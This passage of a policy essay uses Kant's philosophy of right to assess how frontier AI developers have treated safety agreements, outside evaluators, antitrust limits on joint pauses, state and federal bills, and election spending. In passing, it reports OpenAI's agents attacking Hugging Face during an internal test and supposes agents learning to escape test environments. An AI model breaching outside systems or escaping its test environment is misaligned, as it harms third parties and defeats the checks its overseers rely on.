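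The Accord could still lead to something stronger. The signatories accepted that its measures might eventually become law, and Amodei called it only "a start". If a legislature later made outside audits compulsory, there would already be experienced auditors and companies used to being audited. Until then, the Accord is slightly better than a set of matching promises, because an outsider will examine the controls even if rivals never read the report.

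### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November has signatories in several countries but commits them to less. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

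The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published by the Dutch government among others, calls the risks "inherently global" and acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage them all alone. This is close to Kant's reason for requiring people to enter a lawful condition together. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

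Shared alerts could be useful to a rival. If OpenAI discovered that its agents had learned to escape a common type of test environment, Anthropic could check its own. But an alert covers only an incident that a company has noticed and chosen to disclose, so rivals learn little from it about whether the company is restraining itself. A rival would also struggle to prove a breach, because a company that skipped outside testing could reply that testing had not been appropriate. Google and Meta are absent from the Paris Call, so even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept every promise in it, they would have no reason to expect the same of two of their main competitors.

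### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn far more than either agreement would reveal. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

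Of all the arrangements in place in December 2026, these give a rival the most information. METR works inside both companies, so in principle it could compare their practices and tell each whether the other was as careful as it claimed, without passing on secrets. But OpenAI can request delays. A report that arrives three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced, and it can't help a rival decide whether to hold back this month.

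Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR's staff have comparable access but less power. A bank examiner works for a public supervisor that can order the bank to change its conduct and restrict its business if it refuses. If METR finds that Anthropic has broken a promise, it can publish that, and customers, employees or officials may react, but METR cannot order Anthropic to stop. To become more like a bank examiner, METR would need to work under a public body with the authority to act on its reports.

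A published finding might occasionally lead to a lawsuit. Han and colleagues note that governments can indirectly enforce voluntary standards through programmes against deceptive business practices. If evaluators reported that a company lacked a safeguard it advertised, a prosecutor might use their report. But the offence would be deception, so a company that openly abandoned the safeguard might escape liability. Rivals would therefore have some assurance that the company was describing its safeguards truthfully, but no assurance that it would keep them.

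### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that wanted stronger assurance could sign a contract to pause together, and a court could enforce it if it were lawful. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce safety agreements. In the United States, however, the pause contract might be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

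The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. There is little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies formally agree to pause. An intermediate version, in which each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

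The features that could make a pause reliable, such as a firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and penalties for leaving, would therefore also help a prosecutor prove an illegal agreement. The law tolerates a pause without these features, but such a pause gives developers no assurance that their rivals will comply.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation,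 triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who aren't bound by federal enforcement decisions.

Kant's argument gives even someone who is sure that a pause would be wise a reason to take this obstacle seriously. A ban on private agreements to limit output is itself a public law. If the leading companies decided together that the public was better off without new models, they would be deciding for customers, smaller competitors and everyone else affected. Section 14 of the Doctrine of Right rules out this kind of authority, since a group's will is still a particular will. The engineers may have been right that cheap bridges were dangerous, but they were not entitled to settle the question for everyone.

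If a legislature ordered the same pause, the decision would come from a body entitled to make it. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. He considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. The agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors.

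A mandate would give developers more assurance than permission would. If Congress merely exempted safety agreements from antitrust law, companies could make binding contracts with one another, but a company could refuse to sign, and the signatories might release one another when the pause became expensive. Under a mandate, nobody could leave by private agreement. Between these two options, a law could let an approved group of developers trigger a pause under conditions set by the legislature. Like Anna when she claims land under a public law about acquisition, the developers would then act on their own initiative but with a power that everyone had given them, provided that a public body could review what they did.

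### If the leading firms write the rules

Public authorisation may seem less reassuring if the leading companies, which have the expertise, money and access, draft the law themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for testing new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy. If the large companies in effect choose the rules, a smaller developer could say that it is still subject to its competitors' will, which the state now enforces.

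People can obey a law without obeying the person who drafted it. Suppose Anna knows more about surveying than anyone else in the district and drafts its boundary law. If the legislature hears objections, makes any changes it wants and adopts the result, and a court then applies the law to Anna as strictly as to Bruno, he is not obeying her. He would be obeying her if the law gave disputed land to whoever had owned a plough the longest and that person was Anna.

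Kant's test of whether a whole people could possibly consent to a law can help here. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he applies it to a war tax. If the tax falls on everyone proportionately, people cannot call it unjust just because they think the war is unnecessary. But a whole people could not agree to a tax that burdened some landowners and spared others of the same class.

By this test, a safety law can be fair even if it is harder on small companies. Han and colleagues mention the worry that heavy regulation makes it hard for start-ups to compete and leaves a few large firms dominant. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the people at risk need the same protection whether its developer has 50 employees or 5,000. A start-up that cannot afford the safeguards is in the same position as Northern when it cannot afford timber. A law would fail the test if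 it exempted models that the leading companies had already released, or let those companies decide which newcomers received a licence, because it would then treat developers of equally dangerous models differently.

In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some details of a test for biological weapons may have to stay secret, since publishing them could help the people it is meant to stop. But unless the general standard is public, a smaller developer cannot tell whether officials are applying the same one to OpenAI. Kant argues in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. A framework designed to favour the companies that helped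 to write it would probably fail that test, but outsiders cannot check whether the White House's framework does while it remains secret.

Kant's test of possible consent is also rather weak. A people could consent to many laws that suit the largest companies, such as a reporting rule based on the paperwork they already produce. Legislators may accept such a rule because they depend on those companies for information. Open hearings, independent experts and a regulator with its own technical staff would reduce this dependence but not remove it.

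Having no law would not solve the problem, however. Each leading company would set its own standard and judge its own compliance, so a smaller competitor and the public would have even less say than under a law the companies helped to draft. With a law, the competitor and the public can at least challenge it in court or ask a later legislature to change it. The objection is much stronger against a law that prevents such challenges or changes, for example by giving the leading companies a permanent veto over amendments. Bruno could not regard that law as partly his own, however carefully it was drafted.

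## Whether developers have worked for binding rules

If developers owe one another an effort to make common rules, their records on actual bills are better evidence of that effort than their essays and petitions. The latter are weak evidence because a developer could support rules in general while opposing every bill, just as Bruno could praise the idea of a judge for years while rejecting every candidate.

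### Four tests

The duty to enter a lawful condition suggests four questions about a developer's conduct.

1. Does it support rules that bind itself? A public law binds the person who proposed it, so a rule that restricts only foreign or smaller rivals does not count.
2. Does it accept outside judgement of its own case? Anna has to accept that a judge may rule against her. Similarly, somebody other than the developer must be able to find it in breach and act on the finding.
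3. Does it avoid blocking workable rules? Bruno may argue against a bad draft, but if he opposes every draft and offers none that he would accept, he is keeping the state of nature in place.
4. Does it act while the outcome is still open? Praising a law after it has passed does almost nothing to bring it about.

The tests matter most for developers that use the lack of common rules as an excuse. A rule counts as workable here if a government could pass and enforce it and it would reduce the danger, even if the developers would have written it differently.

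### State bills from 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. Anthropic asked for amendments. After the sponsor accepted many of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that California "should probably pass" it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

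Musk therefore gave SB 1047 the clearest support of the five. Anthropic's position is harder to assess. Seeking amendments is a normal part of lawmaking, but one of Anthropic's main requests was to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. That would have weakened outside judgement when it matters most, before a catastrophe that no court could undo.

SB 53 required less, and more companies accepted it. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, less than a week before the final vote, arguing that the choice was between developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". In August, OpenAI had instead urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had made certain federal or European commitments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's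 chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That claim fits OpenAI's actions after SB 53 passed better than its actions before.

Anthropic did not support every bill from the start. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the act that December, after Governor Hochul agreed to a version closer to California's law.

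On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. One would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four in the past, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature. The endorsements could still have mattered, because Newsom could have vetoed the bills as he had vetoed SB 1047, but they came after the stage at which opponents usually weaken or block a bill.

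### Replacing state law with federal law

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also called for federal law to override state laws. Later that year the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for companies including Google and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

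Overriding state law, or preemption, does not by itself fail any of the tests. If Congress replaced several state laws with one federal law that was at least as strong, developers across the country would come closer to having a common rule. Amodei suggested a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws. But a ban with no federal standard behind it would remove state rules before there was a federal one to replace them. By this measure, the ten-year ban was an attempt to block workable rules, whatever its supporters hoped Congress would do later.

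OpenAI's later proposals combine preemption of state laws with federal duties. Its blueprint of 2 June 2026 would base a federal law on SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill, add yearly outside audits, and preempt state laws on the same risks. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a state bill that also included yearly outside audits. The company could reply that it had objected to other parts of the bill and to a state making the rule, and that the technology had changed. Still, SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory for OpenAI's largest competitors as well.

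The blueprint is weaker on outside judgement. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But the centre would recommend safeguards, "not … approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A judge with these powers could inspect the strip and publish an opinion, but Anna would still decide whether to move her fence. In stronger parts of the blueprint, OpenAI called for enforceable consequences when companies fail to meet their safety obligations, and opposed blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

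The blueprint would also have required companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models". About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the blueprint's wording would not have covered that incident. By September, OpenAI's Lehane was asking for a law that would have covered it, by requiring a developer to notify any organisation whose security its models had broken through during development or evaluation.

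The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, wrote that the blueprint "exceeds expectations a lot". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* was less favourable about OpenAI's request in September, noting that a well-resourced laboratory already did everything on the list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Both assessments can be right, because a duty that a company already fulfils still prevents it from changing its mind later, even if accepting that duty requires little change now.

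### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political committees tied to developers took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. The table draws on donor records in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), on Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and on sums reported by Axios in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and by Anthropic (2026).

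| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funders | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $12.5 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, which the recipient may not use to influence elections |
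| Money raised | $75.5 million by 31 March 2026 | More than $80 million by the end of June, by its own account |

Meta paid for its own groups. The New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups by 22 June. It attributed the other $45.2 million in its total to the two networks, and none to Google or SpaceX.

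AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to Stan. They spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the support for Bores at nearly $19 million because it counted three groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, found that the race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

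Campaigning against a legislator is lawful persuasion, so it differs from paying farmers to stay away from the meeting where the district chooses its judge. But a large campaign against someone who has just written a safety law gives other legislators a reason not to write one. Whether this counts as blocking workable rules depends on what else the funders support. Leading the Future could point to its call for a national rulebook, but this defence is weaker the more lightly that rulebook would regulate.

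OpenAI supports the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, funded a network that tried to defeat the Act's co-author. In June the company said that employees who make donations "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objected that the statement left out Lehane, who had helped advise on the network's creation. His role is harder to separate from the company than Brockman's donation, because his job is to represent OpenAI to governments. Brockman told staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes this change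 to pressure from employees.

Anthropic is also not fully separate from election spending. It barred Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, from using its gifts to influence elections. But in February, the month of the first gift, the nonprofit's Democratic arm spent $450,000 supporting Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A gift restricted to public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). His donation and Brockman's should be judged by the same standard, either as reflecting on Anthropic and OpenAI or as private acts.

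### The five developers compared

In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and all five companies had to decide whether to sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in another way.

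| Developer | Supports rules that bind itself | Accepts outside judgement | Avoids blocking workable rules | Acts while the outcome is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, sometimes after asking for weaker ones | Partly | Mostly | Yes, though close to the final votes |
| OpenAI | Yes in 2026, much less before | Partly | Mixed | Late on state bills, earlier on federal law |
| Google DeepMind | Some evidence, mainly in Europe | Partly | No in 2024 and 2025 | Little evidence |
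| Meta | Little evidence | Little evidence | No in 2024 and 2025 | No on SB 53 |
| SpaceX's AI division | Yes on SB 1047, little evidence since | Partly | Little evidence of blocking safety rules | Yes on SB 1047 |

The entries for Google DeepMind rely mostly on what its parent company did, which may not match what the laboratory's leaders wanted. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put forward his own ideas on AI governance in July 2026, and its head of AI safety signed "Pacing the Frontier". The record for SpaceX's AI division is short, and much of it is one post by Musk. In December 2025 xAI sued to overturn a California law on disclosing training data. That suit does not count against it here, because a company that challenges a law in court is submitting to a judge.

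All five companies except SpaceX's AI division have a longer record of influencing rules than of accepting burdensome ones, and no law has made a company stop training a model. Anthropic has done better, but mainly by supporting disclosure laws that largely matched its existing practice.

### The charge of pretext

A critic might accuse a developer of using the duty to make law as an excuse to keep racing. The developer drops a promise to restrain itself, on the grounds that its rivals would not do the same, and then calls for rules that would bind everyone, expecting that they will never be adopted. Each step looks reasonable, but together they let the developer have a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up.

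The charge does not depend on the developer lying. Suppose a law would cost a developer $5 billion, and the developer's public support raises the chance of the law passing by a tenth of a percentage point. Supporting the law would cost the developer $5 million on average. The reputation it gains among customers, employees and regulators could easily be worth more, so the developer could benefit from calling for the law even if it hoped the law would fail. If the law passed and required only what the developer already did, it might hurt smaller competitors more than the developer.

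Some of the timing is consistent with the charge. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, after concluding that the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety. In the same month it gave $20 million to a group promoting regulation. OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do, and later called for mandatory federal rules, which Congress has not passed. The sums do not refute the charge either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) notes that the two companies are each worth close to $1 trillion, and Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.004% of that.

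To count as evidence against the charge, a company's action would have to put the company at a disadvantage. It could support a bill that had a real chance of passing and would slow its own best model, or ask for a regulator that could block its releases. Amodei's November outline of a legal speed limit comes close to this, because the limit would restrict the kind of research that Anthropic considers most powerful. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting the limit when a bill was close to a vote and a rival was ahead.

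### The companies' replies

The companies can answer that disagreeing about which rules are good is not obstruction. OpenAI argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and take resources away from safety, and that states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. These arguments concern who should judge, and are consistent with having a judge. The two political networks may also disagree less than their public fight suggests. A CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described their policy differences as far more nuanced than being for or against regulation.

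Kant's account allows this reply, since Anna may argue that the proposed boundary law is badly drafted. But if she tells the district that only the province can settle the matter, and then tells the province that only the emperor can, her objections leave her under no authority at all. A company can avoid the suspicion that it is doing the same by accepting existing law while it argues for a different one. In 2024, OpenAI offered only federal action that did not yet exist. It moved in that direction in 2026, when it promised to support state laws until Congress acted.

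Developers also reply that a company without a leading model has little influence over the rules, and there is some evidence for this. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier". A company with a mediocre model would probably have had neither opportunity. However, Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act without having a model, and election spending by wealthy companies achieved little. Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across 35 elections.

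Even if the argument from influence justifies staying near the frontier, it makes the four tests more demanding, because a company that endangers people to gain influence over the rules has to use that influence to get rules made. If it stays silent while a workable bill fails, it loses that justification for racing.

### Why conduct matters more than motive

This evidence cannot show why a company acted. Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 because it feared catastrophe, because it already complied, or because it wanted to recruit people who worry about safety. Its leaders may disagree about the reason, or not know it themselves. Kant's concept of right makes the question less important, because others can compel an action but not a motive. A company that supports binding rules only to improve its reputation still does what right requires if it obeys them once they exist.

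This is consistent with Kant's claim that people do wrong in the highest degree when they intend to remain in the state of nature, because an intention is different from a motive, and courts routinely infer intentions from conduct. If Bruno pays to defeat every proposal for a judge, he evidently intends to have none, whether he acts from greed or from a sincere fear of bad judges. The same would be true of a developer that opposed every enforceable rule, even if its leaders sincerely believed that racing was best for humanity.

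Kant's publicity test from *Toward Perpetual Peace* helps a little more against pretext. If a company announced that it was calling for rules because it expected them never to be adopted, the call would lose its effect, so the plan could work only in secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has such a plan, but they can object to secrecy that would hide one. Both political networks include a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. A developer that wanted others to trust its support for common rules could publish every political gift that it and its senior executives make, along with the amendments its lobbyists request. Legislators could then compare these with its public statements.
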